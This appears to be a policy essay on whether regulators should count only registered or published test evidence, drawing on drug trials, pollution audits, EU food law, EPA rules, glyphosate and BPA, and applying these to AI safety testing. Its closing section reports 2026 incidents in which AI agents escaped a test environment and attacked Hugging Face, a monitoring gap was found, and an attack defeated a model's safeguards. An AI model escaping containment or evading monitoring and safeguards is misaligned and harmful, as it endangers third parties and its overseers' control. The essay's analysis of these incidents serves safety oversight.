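Medical AI is easier to study because researchers can start with a list of products on the market. For *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025), Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues identified 173 AI products for medical imaging that companies could legally sell in Europe in 2023, then searched for peer-reviewed studies of each one.

They found at least one study for 66% of the products, up from 36% of 100 products in 2020. About 59 products still had no published evidence. Of the studies, 45% were conducted independently of the seller, compared with 49% in the earlier count, a difference that could be due to chance.

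The 59 products may still have been tested. European rules require companies to have clinical evidence, and an approved body may have examined it confidentially. That evidence could be strong or weak, and it could include an unfavourable study. The public can see which products lack published studies, which is more than it can learn about employers under the New York law, but it cannot see which studies the companies ran and did not publish.

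### What nobody can learn without a register of tests

Scientists sometimes estimate how many studies are missing from the published record. One method is to examine small studies, whose results should vary widely by chance. If the unfavourable ones are missing, researchers have probably left some studies unpublished. The method needs many similar studies and a margin of error for each, which safety reports often do not provide. In the comparison by Reed and colleagues, for example, only Google gave margins of error for the virology test.

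Looking at the share of failures in published results does not solve the problem either. Suppose developers publish every pass but only some of their failures, and 2% of the published results are failures. If f is the true failure rate and r is the share of failures that developers publish, then:

fr / (1 − f + fr) = 0.02

The share of failures withheld is 1 − r. It depends entirely on the true failure rate, which outsiders don't know.

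| True failure rate | Share of failures withheld |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0% |
| 5% | 61% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 20% | 92% |

The same published record could therefore come from developers who have very safe systems and report every failure, or from developers who hide nine failures out of ten. To tell them apart, someone needs to know how many tests took place. Publishing more detail about each reported test would not help.

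A register of planned tests would show how many results were missing, but not why. If 100 of 1,000 registered tests had no published result, the developers might have cancelled 60 because of technical faults and withheld the results of the other 40 because of what they showed.

A register of tools would also help in New York. At present, an employer with a bad audit can look the same as one that uses no automated hiring tool. If employers had to list every tool they used, with their reasons for thinking the law did not apply, the city could distinguish those that used no tool from those that had decided not to publish an audit.

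## What registration and publication rules achieved where they were imposed

Medicine has had public registers of planned trials for more than twenty years, so researchers can check what happened to results that companies would rather not publish. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives the plan for a drug trial before the trial starts, and a company seeking approval must report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, including the failures. The agency therefore has a nearly complete record, and it publishes its reviews, so anyone can compare them with what appeared in medical journals.

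### Antidepressants in the FDA's files and in journals

In 2008, the psychiatrist Erick Turner and his colleagues compared the FDA's assessments of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the journal articles about them. The FDA considered 51% of the trials positive, meaning the drug clearly beat a placebo on the trial's main measure. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought 94% were positive. The results of 23 trials had never been published, according to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, and several articles made a failed trial look like a success.

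Leading medical journals announced in 2004 that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and a 2007 law required companies to register most drug trials and post basic results. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the comparison for four newer drugs in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022).

| | Older drugs (approved 1987–2002) | Newer drugs (approved 2008–2013) |
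|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Failed trials that journals reported accurately | 4 of 37 (11%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Effect size in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Exaggeration in journals | 32% | 21% |

The effect size is the average difference between drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. Journals exaggerated effect sizes less for the newer drugs, but they still omitted or misreported more than half of the failed trials. One company combined two failed trials in a single article and changed how it handled patients who dropped out, which produced a significant result.

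The improvement came from the two newest drugs, both approved in 2013. Journals accurately reported all five failed trials of these drugs, but only two of the ten failed trials of the drugs approved in 2008 and 2011.

Journals accurately reported six of the eight failed trials listed with a registry number, but only one of the seven listed without one. Registration may have discouraged companies from hiding failures. But five of the seven trials without a registry number tested the same drug, vilazodone, and companies may have been more likely to register trials they already meant to publish. Turner and colleagues think the policy changes probably played a major role, though lawsuits and bad publicity might have had much the same effect without them.

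Journals published the two trials in which vilazodone succeeded but not the five in which it failed. If a drug has no effect, a trial will still show a significant benefit about 2.5% of the time. A reader who believed there were only two trials would put the chance of two such flukes at 0.025², or about 0.06%. The chance of at least two in seven trials is about 1.2%, roughly 19 times as high.

That is still a small chance, and three of the five failed trials tested only doses of 20 mg or less, at most half the dose used in the successful trials. The FDA knew about all seven trials and approved the drug. When Turner and colleagues counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the exaggeration for the newer drugs disappeared, although this analysis favours doses that had done well.

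The FDA's complete file protected the agency's decisions from publication bias but did much less for doctors, who mostly learned about the drugs from journals.

### Heart trials after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only two (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publishing them, but none of the earlier ones.

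Registration requires researchers to name their main outcome. Before 2000, a team could measure several outcomes and present the best one as the main result. Kaplan and Irvin found that 12 of the 25 later trials had a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If the researchers had been free to feature those measures, they could have claimed success in 12 to 14 of the trials (48% to 56%), which is close to the earlier rate.

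This is suggestive, but the study can't show that registration caused the fall, as Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge. All of the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000.

There are reasons to doubt some of the other explanations for the fall in trials finding a benefit. The later trials were about as likely to compare the treatment with a placebo (64%, against 60% earlier), so tougher comparisons don't explain it. Nor does greater precision, which should have led trials to find more benefits. Other explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The Institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, and may have chosen questions with more uncertain answers.

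The American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before then. Registration therefore came too late to commit those trials to a plan before they started, though it could still have stopped researchers from changing the main outcome when they wrote up the results.

### Whether anyone obeys the rules

A register is much less useful if sponsors don't post the results they are required to. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) followed 4,209 trials that had to report under American law. Sponsors posted 41% of the results within the one-year deadline and 64% eventually. Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues (2018) found that sponsors had posted about half of the results due under European rules. The rate was 68% for companies but 11% for universities and other non-commercial sponsors.

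Compliance may have changed since then, but weak enforcement was a lasting problem. Turner and colleagues reported in 2022 that more than $5 billion in accrued American fines remained uncollected, which they blamed on a lack of political will.

Even so, outsiders could calculate these percentages because they had a list of the trials, which AI safety testing lacks.

A registered plan also does little good if nobody compares it with the published article. The COMPare project (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their plans. In 58 of them, the researchers had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. All five journals had endorsed reporting guidelines that forbid this. The team sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. An AI regulator that required registered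 plans would need staff to read them, as the FDA does.

### Registered Reports

Some journals go further and decide whether to publish a study before anyone knows the results. In this format, called a Registered Report, reviewers assess the question and the method. If they approve, the journal promises to publish whatever the researchers find, as long as the researchers follow the plan.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles but only 44% of the Registered Reports.

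Selective reporting may not explain the whole gap, because researchers chose which format to use. They might have used Registered Reports for riskier ideas, and many of the Registered Reports repeated earlier studies that people already doubted. But even those that tested new ideas supported their hypothesis only about half the time. Psychologists' hypotheses are very unlikely to be right 96% of the time, so selective reporting probably accounts for much of the gap.

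By late 2021, more than 300 journals had adopted the format or offered it as an option, though Turner and colleagues complain that the major medical journals were slow to do so.

An AI regulator could copy part of the Registered Report format by agreeing the tests and pass marks with a developer before testing starts. That would prevent later arguments about whether a test was any good. The developer would still have a motive to cheat, however, because it would need to pass, whereas a psychologist with a Registered Report gets published whatever the result.

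### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have their pollution audited every year. The plants chose and paid their own auditors, much as AI developers will under the Illinois law. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 plants and the state's pollution regulator.

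About half of the plants kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A second team measured pollution again at some of the plants to check the auditors' figures. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants in this group also reduced their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out about it.

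This experiment is better evidence of cause than the medical studies because the researchers chose at random which plants got the new system. But they changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. Assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally might have achieved little without the repeat measurements.

Repeat measurements would be harder in AI than in pollution monitoring, where an inspector can put a probe in the same chimney. Two competent teams may disagree about how to test whether a model is dangerous.

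### Article 32b of EU food law

European food law contains the closest existing equivalent to a selection requirement. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381* (2019) added it to the general food law as Article 32b after a dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate. Since 27 March 2021, it has applied to companies whose products need a scientific opinion from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), such as the makers of new foods and pesticides.

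1. The company notifies EFSA of each study it commissions or carries out to support an application. It gives the title, scope, laboratory, starting date and planned completion date. The law says to do this "without delay", which EFSA interprets as before the study starts.
2. A laboratory in the EU separately notifies EFSA of the same study. Laboratories elsewhere have to do so only if an agreement with their country provides for it.
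3. The company submits its application with all the studies it notified. The application is invalid if a notified study is missing, or if the company relies on a study that nobody notified, unless it has a valid justification.
4. EFSA publishes the studies, except for confidential details such as manufacturing processes, and asks the public whether other relevant data exist.

The second step makes bad studies harder to hide. EFSA can compare the company's list of studies with the laboratory's, so a company that wants to hide a study needs its laboratory to break the law too.

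Outsiders don't have to notify EFSA of their studies, and EFSA is also supposed to search the scientific literature. This resembles the one-sided rule discussed earlier, except that outsiders can also submit reassuring studies.

Article 32b requires much less detail than PREP-Eval. A title and scope don't fix the analysis, so a company could still try several analyses and emphasise the most favourable. But EFSA has the full study and can do its own analysis. When a product's authorisation is up for renewal, the company must also describe how it will carry out its planned studies, and EFSA consults the public on their design.

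A company that failed to notify a study can notify it late and apply again, but as a penalty EFSA will wait six months before checking whether the new application is valid. If a company secretly ran five studies in a non-EU country without an agreement and notified only the best one afterwards, it would lose six months, and EFSA might never learn about the other four.

Studies can also stay hidden if the company abandons the product. EFSA publishes the notified information only after it receives an application, so a company that gets alarming results and never applies doesn't have to share them. That matters less when the product never reaches the market, but the results might have helped a company developing something similar.

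### The first novel-food applications

Many early applications failed under the new rule. NutraIngredients' *Novel Foods* (2023), a guest article by the consultancy Sandwalk Bioventures, examined applications for novel foods, foods that people in the EU did not eat in significant quantities before May 1997. Companies had submitted 51 applications since the rule took effect. EFSA had completed its first check of 19 and terminated ten of them, all for breaking the notification rules.

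Those ten applications relied on 74 studies covered by the rule. The companies had notified only five of these properly (7%), 71% late and 22% not at all.

The 7% figure understates general compliance because it leaves out the nine applications that passed. The figures also come from a consultancy's analysis of EFSA's decisions, not from EFSA itself. Still, the rule eliminated ten of the first 19 applications, so either misconduct was common or the rule confused applicants.

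The requirement to notify EFSA of studies mostly confused companies about which tests counted. They generally notified their animal and human safety studies correctly and on time. Of the tests that EFSA objected to, 71% concerned what the product contained or how stable it was. Many companies apparently didn't realise that a routine laboratory analysis counted as a study.

EFSA terminated four more applications over the next three months and then clarified its guidance. Companies no longer have to notify EFSA of analyses of a product's composition or tests that validate a method, but they must still notify it of stability studies (Almagro and Gosálbez, *Novel Foods*, 2023). Failures to notify composition and related analyses on time had contributed to over 60% of all terminations, so the clarification should have prevented many later ones. By 2025, companies could also justify a missing notification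 when they applied (EFSA, *The novel food application process*, 2025).

AI developers would face the same problem on a larger scale. They run huge numbers of quick automated tests while they build a model, and a rule that covered all of them would be easy to break by accident. A rule that covered only "important" tests would let the developer decide which ones were important. EFSA dealt with this by listing the kinds of test its rule doesn't cover, which seems sensible but took more than two years.

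### Complaints and delays

In May 2025, agri-food industry groups representing thousands of businesses published *Open letter for a high performing EFSA* (FoodDrinkEurope, 2025). They complained about disproportionate administrative burdens and long timelines, according to Euroseeds' *Leading business and agri-food industry stakeholders call for a more efficient EFSA* (2025). These complaints cover EFSA's work generally, not just Article 32b. EUPHA (2025), a public health association with less to gain from faster approvals, also wants the EU to streamline the 2019 reform, as long as companies and officials remain accountable.

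*The novel food evaluation process delays access to food innovation* (Le Bloch, Rouault and Langhi, 2025) reports that 292 novel-food applications from 2018 to 2024 took an average of 2.56 years from submission to publication. A six-month penalty would add about 20% to that. But many of these applications predate the notification rule, and EFSA's requests for further data also cause delays, so the average doesn't show how much of the delay comes from Article 32b.

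The European Commission has been evaluating EFSA's performance from 2017 to 2024, a period that includes almost four years of the new rule. It was due to adopt its report by 28 March 2026 (EFSA, 2024). *EFSA's biological hazards work backed in survey* (Food Safety News, 2025) reports that the public consultation received 188 submissions, 59 of them from industry. These opinions can help show how burdensome the rule is, but they can't show whether companies now hide fewer studies. Measuring that would require knowing how many they hid before 2021, when there was no register.

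### Preregistering for the next language model

Requiring notification before a study starts works best when studies are slow and expensive. A feeding trial in rats takes months and involves a laboratory that can report the trial. A test of a language model may take minutes, so a researcher can easily run it before registering it.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a protocol for researchers who use a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to sort thousands of documents. Such a researcher can p-hack by changing the prompt or settings until the model gives the desired answer. Under the protocol, the researcher develops the method on existing models, then registers it along with a rule for which future models are eligible. The result that counts comes from the first eligible model released after registration,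 since the researcher can't have tried out prompts on it beforehand.

They tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. The true figure was presumably zero, because chatbots were not yet widely available. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer about half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models from four companies, and counted a result as manipulated if it was at least three percentage points too high.

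| | AI-written reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | 0% | 50% |
| Counted as manipulated | 3% or more | 53% or more |
| Manipulated results | 23 | 44 |
| Stopped by moving to the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |
| Carried over to the next model | 6 (26%) | 12 (27%) |
| Share of all valid results that were manipulated | 12% | 24% |

Most of these tests were retrospective, but Thomas and colleagues also registered their own experiment on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven combinations had produced manipulated results on the previous model, but six of them failed to do so on Grok 4.20.

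The last row of the table, which can be calculated from their published results, makes the food-diary figures less impressive. A combination that had worked on one model exceeded the threshold on the next 27% of the time, compared with 24% for all results, so many of the supposed manipulations may have been luck. Random guessing on 100 pairs would produce a score of 53 or more about 31% of the time. Only two of the 44 results reached 59%, the level that Thomas and colleagues give for conventional statistical significance. Lucky results tend not to repeat, so a fresh set of diaries might have exposed these just as well.

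The reviews are a better test because every review labelled as AI-written was a mistake. In that test, a combination that had worked once had a 26% chance of working on the next model, compared with 12% for an average combination, so some manipulation does carry over. A researcher who chose the most promising combination would do a little better in some cases, but the protocol still stopped at least 60% of attempts.

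Waiting for a new model would not be enough without registration. Five of the 22 results from Grok 4.20 were above the thresholds, so a researcher could have tried every combination and picked one of those. Registration is also weaker if it can be kept secret. If each manipulated method has a 27% chance of carrying over to a new model and the chances are independent, a researcher who registers five has about an 80% chance that at least one will work. Thomas and colleagues point out that some registries flag near-duplicates or eventually make every registration public.

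In the food-diary simulations, the protocol did not make real effects noticeably harder to detect. The wait it requires is also fairly short. Someone who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of about ten days for the next model.

A developer can't use this method to show that its current model is safe, since a result from the next model would be about a different system. But if a safety test relies on an AI grader, the developer could register the grading instructions and use the next eligible model that another company releases as the grader. The developer should not use its own next model, because it would know about that model before everyone else and could decide when to release it.

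## What is lost when unpublished or unregistered evidence is excluded

When EFSA terminated ten early novel-food applications for breaking its notification rules, it probably rejected some good studies along with any bad ones. Any strict rule excludes some good evidence, and how much depends on who can comply. A company can register its next study, but a researcher who promised patients confidentiality decades ago can't publish their records now. Evidence from accidents can't be registered in advance because no one knows when they will happen.

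### The EPA's science transparency rule

In April 2018 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a rule that, according to the American Action Forum, required it to ensure that the dose-response data and models behind its major regulations were public, in enough detail for others to check them. Dose-response data show how harm changes with exposure, so they largely determine how strict a pollution limit should be. The head of the agency could make exceptions if publication wasn't feasible.

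In March 2020 the agency extended the proposal to all data and models. It asked the public to choose between a version that would have excluded important studies whose data nobody could check and one that would have given those studies less weight.

The final rule, the EPA's *Strengthening Transparency in Pivotal Science Underlying Significant Regulatory Actions* (2021), took the milder option and again covered only dose-response data. Officials would assess all relevant studies for quality and identify the few that determined the size of the limit. They would then check whether the data from those studies were available for independent experts to reanalyse, either publicly or through restricted access that protected privacy. A study that failed this check would get "lesser consideration", and officials would have to explain why. The rule listed factors for deciding how much less consideration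 to give, such as the study's quality and whether other evidence supported it, but gave no numbers.

The difference between the two versions can be large. Suppose a big confidential study finds that a pollutant raises the death rate by 10%, with a standard error of 2 percentage points. A smaller study with public data finds 4%, with a standard error of 4 points. The table shows the two results combined, each weighted by its precision.

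| Treatment of the confidential study | Combined estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 8.8% | 5.3% to 12.3% |
| Half its normal weight | 8.0% | 4.3% to 11.7% |
| Excluded | 4.0% | −3.8% to 11.8% |

Halving the confidential study's weight barely changes the answer, but excluding the study leaves the agency unable to say whether the pollutant kills anyone. If the study were badly flawed, excluding it would be an improvement.

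### Defenders and critics of the rule

Supporters argued that people who have to live with a regulation should be able to check the science behind it. Andrew Wheeler, who ran the EPA, told The Washington Times (2021) that the rule would let the public check the agency's work without releasing personal information. Independent experts could look for mistakes and try other assumptions. In the rule's preamble, the EPA argued that journals' policies were not enough. It cited one study in which an average of 35% of articles had data available after their journals adopted data-sharing policies, and another in which researchers could obtain both data and code for only 44% of 204 articles in *Science*.

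These figures show that there was a problem, but they also suggest that a strict rule would exclude a lot of research, including studies that may be correct even though their datasets are missing.

Critics worried most about two long studies of air pollution, the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society's Cancer Prevention Study II. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *The Downfall of the “Secret Science” Rule* calls them the bedrock of American regulation of particulate pollution. Participants gave researchers their medical, work and home details on condition that the information stayed confidential. Removing names might not protect them, since people could often identify a participant from their town, job and date of death.

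Confidential data can be checked without being published. The Six Cities researchers reported in 1993 that the adjusted death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. They later gave their confidential records to a team with no stake in the original result, chosen by the Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and the car industry fund jointly. The team's reanalysis, published in 2000, put the difference at 28%.

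The final rule let the administrator exempt a study if a third party had reanalysed its data, or if researchers had completed the data before January 2021, so the Six Cities Study could have qualified on both grounds. The Harvard program says the rule excluded such studies by default, which overstates what the text did. The program's better objection is that each exemption required a written justification that opponents could challenge in court. The administrator also didn't have to grant exemptions, and could have exempted studies that favoured one side.

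The rule would also have treated confidential evidence unequally. Environmental statutes overrode the rule where the two conflicted, and the rule didn't cover permits or decisions about individual companies. Pesticide makers, who often submit confidential studies under the pesticide law, could therefore have continued much as before, while university studies based on confidential patient data would have been given less weight.

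The rule was in force for less than four weeks. The EPA had issued it under a law that lets departments manage their internal affairs. On 27 January 2021 a federal judge in Montana found that the rule went beyond internal management, because it determined how the agency should weigh science in future regulations, and he delayed its effective date. The new Biden administration then asked him to vacate the rule, and he did on 1 February, according to the EPA's *Implementation of Vacatur*. He ruled on the agency's legal authority, so his decision is little evidence of whether the policy was wise. Since the rule covered only regulations proposed after 6 January, there is no record of how it would have worked.

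The agency could still rely on confidential health studies. It tightened the limit on fine particles in 2024, and a federal appeals court rejected challenges to the new limit in June 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PM2.5 NAAQS Quick Take* (2026).

### Executive Order 14303

President Trump returned to the subject in May 2025 with an executive order covering every federal agency, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (White House, 2025). It defines "gold standard" science by nine qualities, including being reproducible, transparent and free of conflicts of interest. Supporters such as the Competitive Enterprise Institute see the order as a response to the many published findings that other scientists can't reproduce (*Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*).

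The order tells agencies to consider each relevant piece of information according to its quality and relevance, which is close to the position that all evidence should count. Transparency is one of several things that affect quality, and the order doesn't tell agencies to ignore studies with confidential data. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Trump Signed Executive Order* (2025) compares the order with the earlier EPA rule, which it says required the agency to rely only on studies with public data. That describes the 2018 proposal better than the final rule, and the order differs from both.

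| What the order requires | What it leaves to officials |
|---|---|
| Agencies publish the data and models behind influential scientific information, if they hold them | Which information is influential, and how much publication is "practicable" |
| Employees weigh evidence by its quality and relevance | How much unavailable data should count against a study |
| Employees avoid highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions | Whether an assumption is too cautious, or is "otherwise pertinent" and so allowed |
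| Each agency investigates alleged violations | The outcome, under a senior appointee, since the order gives outsiders no right to sue |

The publication duty covers only data in the agency's possession, so a university could keep its patients' records private. The order also makes exceptions for privacy, business secrets and national security, and the White House budget director can waive any requirement for good cause. A careful agency could follow the order without losing any useful evidence, but one that disliked a finding could probably reject it for lacking one of the nine qualities.

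In *A Response to OSTP Agency Guidance for Implementing Gold Standard Science*, Lupia, Goodman and colleagues (2025) warn that the studies that established that smoking causes lung cancer might not each meet all nine standards, even though together they are convincing. They want agencies to apply the standards mainly to a body of evidence and less to individual studies. They also want critics of a finding to meet the same standards as its supporters, so that no one can use a weak objection to dismiss a strong study.

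The EPA's *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (2026) doesn't show which way the agency is using its discretion. It lists eleven activities from August 2025 to January 2026, including renewing advisory committee charters, appointing peer review coordinators and starting a fluoride assessment. It doesn't list studies that the agency gave less weight to or set aside. The agency says it routinely applies the standard to all its scientific work, but it is still developing metrics to tell whether its methods are effective.

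Salon's *A huge setback* (2026) describes a memo in which the EPA's deputy administrator told staff to review their use of more than 500 chemical assessments by the agency's own scientists, and cautioned outsiders against using the assessments in future regulations. A lawyer who has worked for both chemical companies and environmental groups said polluters could now cite the memo to challenge almost any limit based on one of these assessments. The agency replied that nobody could ignore existing limits and that any change would have to go through a public process.

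These assessments were mostly public and had gone through many rounds of review, so lack of publication can't have been the main complaint. The memo repeated the industry's argument that the assessments were too cautious.

The agency also cited the order when it reconsidered formaldehyde. Zaleski (2026), in *EPA Seeks Public Comment On Updated Formaldehyde Risk Assessment Under TSCA*, reports that the agency proposed to drop two toxicity values from the same programme and base a short-term exposure limit on irritation of the eyes and airways. The agency still found that formaldehyde posed an unreasonable risk. Two advisory committees had raised concerns about the old values, so the proposal may reflect an ordinary scientific disagreement. However, Gehrke and Pacenza (2026), in *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising “Gold Standard” Suppression*, say agencies have used the vague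 standard to justify removing scientific information from public view.

### Glyphosate

In 2015 the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup, as probably carcinogenic to humans. Eight months later, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) said it was unlikely to cause cancer in people.

IARC considers only publicly available evidence. EFSA also used unpublished studies that manufacturers had submitted for approval. The two bodies also differed in other ways, so the unpublished studies may not explain their disagreement.

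EFSA was deciding whether to support approval of glyphosate itself. IARC also considered the products that farmers spray, which contain other chemicals. A study showing that a product damages DNA would matter to IARC but might give EFSA little evidence about glyphosate.

IARC and EFSA analysed the same animal data differently, and publishing more studies would not have resolved this. IARC could use some company studies because they had become public through other agencies' reports. In one of these, a mouse study from 1983, kidney tumours appeared in 1 of 49 untreated males, and in 0 of 49, 1 of 50 and 3 of 50 males at increasing doses. IARC tested for a trend across all four groups, which gives a p-value of 0.034, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Comparing only the highest dose with the untreated group gives a p-value of about 0.32. EFSA gave more weight to such comparisons with the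 untreated group, to tumour rates in untreated mice from other studies, and to the extremely high top dose.

IARC's publication rule limited the human evidence its panel could consider on glyphosate. The Agricultural Health Study, run by US government scientists, had followed more than 50,000 people licensed to apply pesticides. By 2015 it had unpublished data showing no overall link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the cancer that worried IARC most. Aaron Blair, who chaired the panel, knew about the data because he had worked on the study, but the panel couldn't use them. He testified in a lawsuit that the data would have made the "probably carcinogenic" classification less likely, Reuters reported in 2017.

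IARC's classification was based on limited evidence in humans and sufficient evidence in animals. If the panel had downgraded the human evidence to inadequate, its rules would normally have led to a lower category, "possibly carcinogenic", though strong evidence about how a chemical acts can justify an exception. The researchers published the results in late 2017, more than two years too late for the panel. The results don't prove that glyphosate is safe, and a 2019 analysis that combined them with other studies found a 41% higher risk of the lymphoma among the most heavily exposed people.

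EFSA's approach had the opposite problem, because outsiders couldn't properly check the company studies. In 2019 an EU court annulled EFSA's refusal to release parts of them. The dispute helped bring about Article 32b, the EU's rule on notifying studies. EFSA itself may not see every company study. Mie and Rudén (2023) looked at 35 studies of how pesticides affect the developing brain that companies had given to American regulators, and found that the companies had not disclosed nine of them to regulators in the EU.

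Studies from different sources can also reach very different results. Charles Benbrook (2019) compared IARC's evidence on DNA damage with that of the US EPA, which also relied heavily on unpublished company studies. About 99% of the company studies were negative, while 70% of the peer-reviewed studies that IARC used were positive. Benbrook has been a paid expert for people suing Monsanto, which developed Roundup. The two sets of studies also often tested different substances. But a regulator that excluded either set would have reviewed very one-sided evidence.

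Publication can also make weak evidence look stronger than it is. A review published in a peer-reviewed journal in 2000, under the names of three outside scientists, concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. It became one of the most cited papers on glyphosate. The journal retracted it in 2025. Internal emails disclosed in lawsuits suggested that Monsanto employees had helped write it without credit, and the editor was also concerned that its conclusions about cancer relied only on unpublished Monsanto studies and left out other long-term studies that already existed. A publication requirement would have admitted this review but excluded the unpublished studies behind it, which a sceptical reader would most want to see.

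### Bisphenol A

Bisphenol A (BPA) is a chemical used in hard plastics and the linings of food cans. It can mimic the hormone oestrogen, and regulators have argued for years about whether small amounts are harmful.

Much of the argument has been about Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), a set of rules for how laboratories keep records, maintain equipment and check their work. American regulators introduced it in the 1970s after discovering fraud at a commercial testing laboratory. Preferring GLP studies is a kind of selection requirement, because it gives more weight to results from an approved procedure.

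In 2008 the FDA's draft assessment of bisphenol A (BPA) relied mainly on two large industry-funded studies that followed Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), and gave little weight to many university studies that had found effects at lower doses. The agency's scientific advisers objected to the exclusion of so many non-GLP studies. The following year, Myers, vom Saal and colleagues argued in *Environmental Health Perspectives* that GLP compliance shows whether a laboratory kept good records, but not whether its experiment could detect the effect being studied. They thought the industry studies had used insensitive animals and outdated methods.

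Rochelle Tyl, who led those studies, replied that the university experiments often used few animals and few doses, and sometimes injected BPA even though people mostly swallow it. Both sides had a point, because an experiment needs to be sensitive as well as large and well documented for its results to be trusted.

The preference for studies that follow Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) also affected whose evidence counted. In a 2005 review of low-dose animal experiments, vom Saal and Hughes found that 94 of 104 government-funded studies reported harmful or other significant effects, while none of the 11 industry-funded studies did. Universities rarely follow GLP, which is expensive, so a GLP rule mostly excludes their work. Some of the 94 positive results may have been due to publication bias.

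American agencies later tried to combine the two approaches. In the CLARITY-BPA project, government scientists ran a large GLP study and supplied animals or tissue from the same experiment to 14 university teams. The teams had to submit their data before they learned which animals had received BPA, which was a good safeguard against selective reporting. But when the main results came out in 2018, the FDA saw little sign of harm at low doses, while many of the university researchers thought they had found some.

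In 2017, after a public consultation, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) published a protocol for reassessing bisphenol A (BPA) that set out in advance how it would find studies, judge their risk of bias and combine them. Studies didn't have to follow Good Laboratory Practice (GLP). EFSA then examined more than 800 new publications, and in April 2023 it cut the daily intake it considered safe from 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight to 0.2 nanograms, a 20,000-fold reduction.

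EFSA based its limit mainly on a study in which mice exposed to BPA had more of a type of immune cell involved in inflammation. The European Medicines Agency disagreed, partly because nobody had shown that this change leads to disease in people. Germany's risk assessment institute used effects on sperm instead and arrived at a limit of 200 nanograms, 1,000 times higher than EFSA's.

The protocol made it harder to accuse EFSA of choosing studies to suit a conclusion. But it couldn't settle whether a change in a mouse's immune cells matters, and it left room for judgement about the calculation. EFSA's 2021 draft had proposed 0.04 nanograms, a fifth of the final figure. If EFSA had kept its preference for GLP studies, it would probably never have relied on the mouse study, and the agencies disagree about whether that would have been a loss.

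### Unplanned findings about AI in 2026

Nobody had registered a study of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The table shows the result of applying two strict rules to that incident and to three other 2026 findings that a fixed list of tests could easily have missed.

| Finding | Decision it could affect | If only registered results count | If only published results count |
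|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack | Whether OpenAI can safely keep running such agents, and with what restrictions | Excluded | Report counts, but redacted material and unpublished transcripts do not |
| Gaps that METR found in Anthropic's monitoring of its agents | Whether to fix the monitoring, and whether a safety case can rely on it | Excluded, unless a registered plan allowed open-ended attacks | Excluded until METR published |
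| Flawed successes that reviewers found in METR's test of GPT-5.4 | How long a task the model can complete | Estimate stays at 13 hours instead of falling to 6 | Both estimates count |
| A single attack that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious query tested | Whether to release the model with those safeguards | Excluded, unless a registered plan allowed open-ended attacks | Counts once published |

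A publication rule for evidence of danger can delay fixes, though it does little damage when nobody needs to act quickly. Anthropic fixed one of the gaps in its monitoring within a day. If it could have acted only on published findings, it would have had to leave the gap open until METR's report came out. Such a rule therefore makes sense, if at all, only for slow decisions such as writing a regulation.

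A registration rule does more harm than a publication rule. A developer can include open-ended attacks in a registered plan, but not accidents, which often provide evidence that planned tests don't. Rare failures mostly turn up in ordinary use because there is so much more of it than testing. Suppose a developer registers 300 tests of whether its agents stay inside their test environment, and none escapes. The true escape rate could still be as high as 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, running the agents 10,000 times a week would lead to about 100 escapes a week.

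After July, a safety case claiming that OpenAI's agents could not leave their test environment would be false, whatever the registered tests had found. A board limited to those tests would still have to treat the claim as supported. The one-sided rule avoids this error by accepting warnings from any source.

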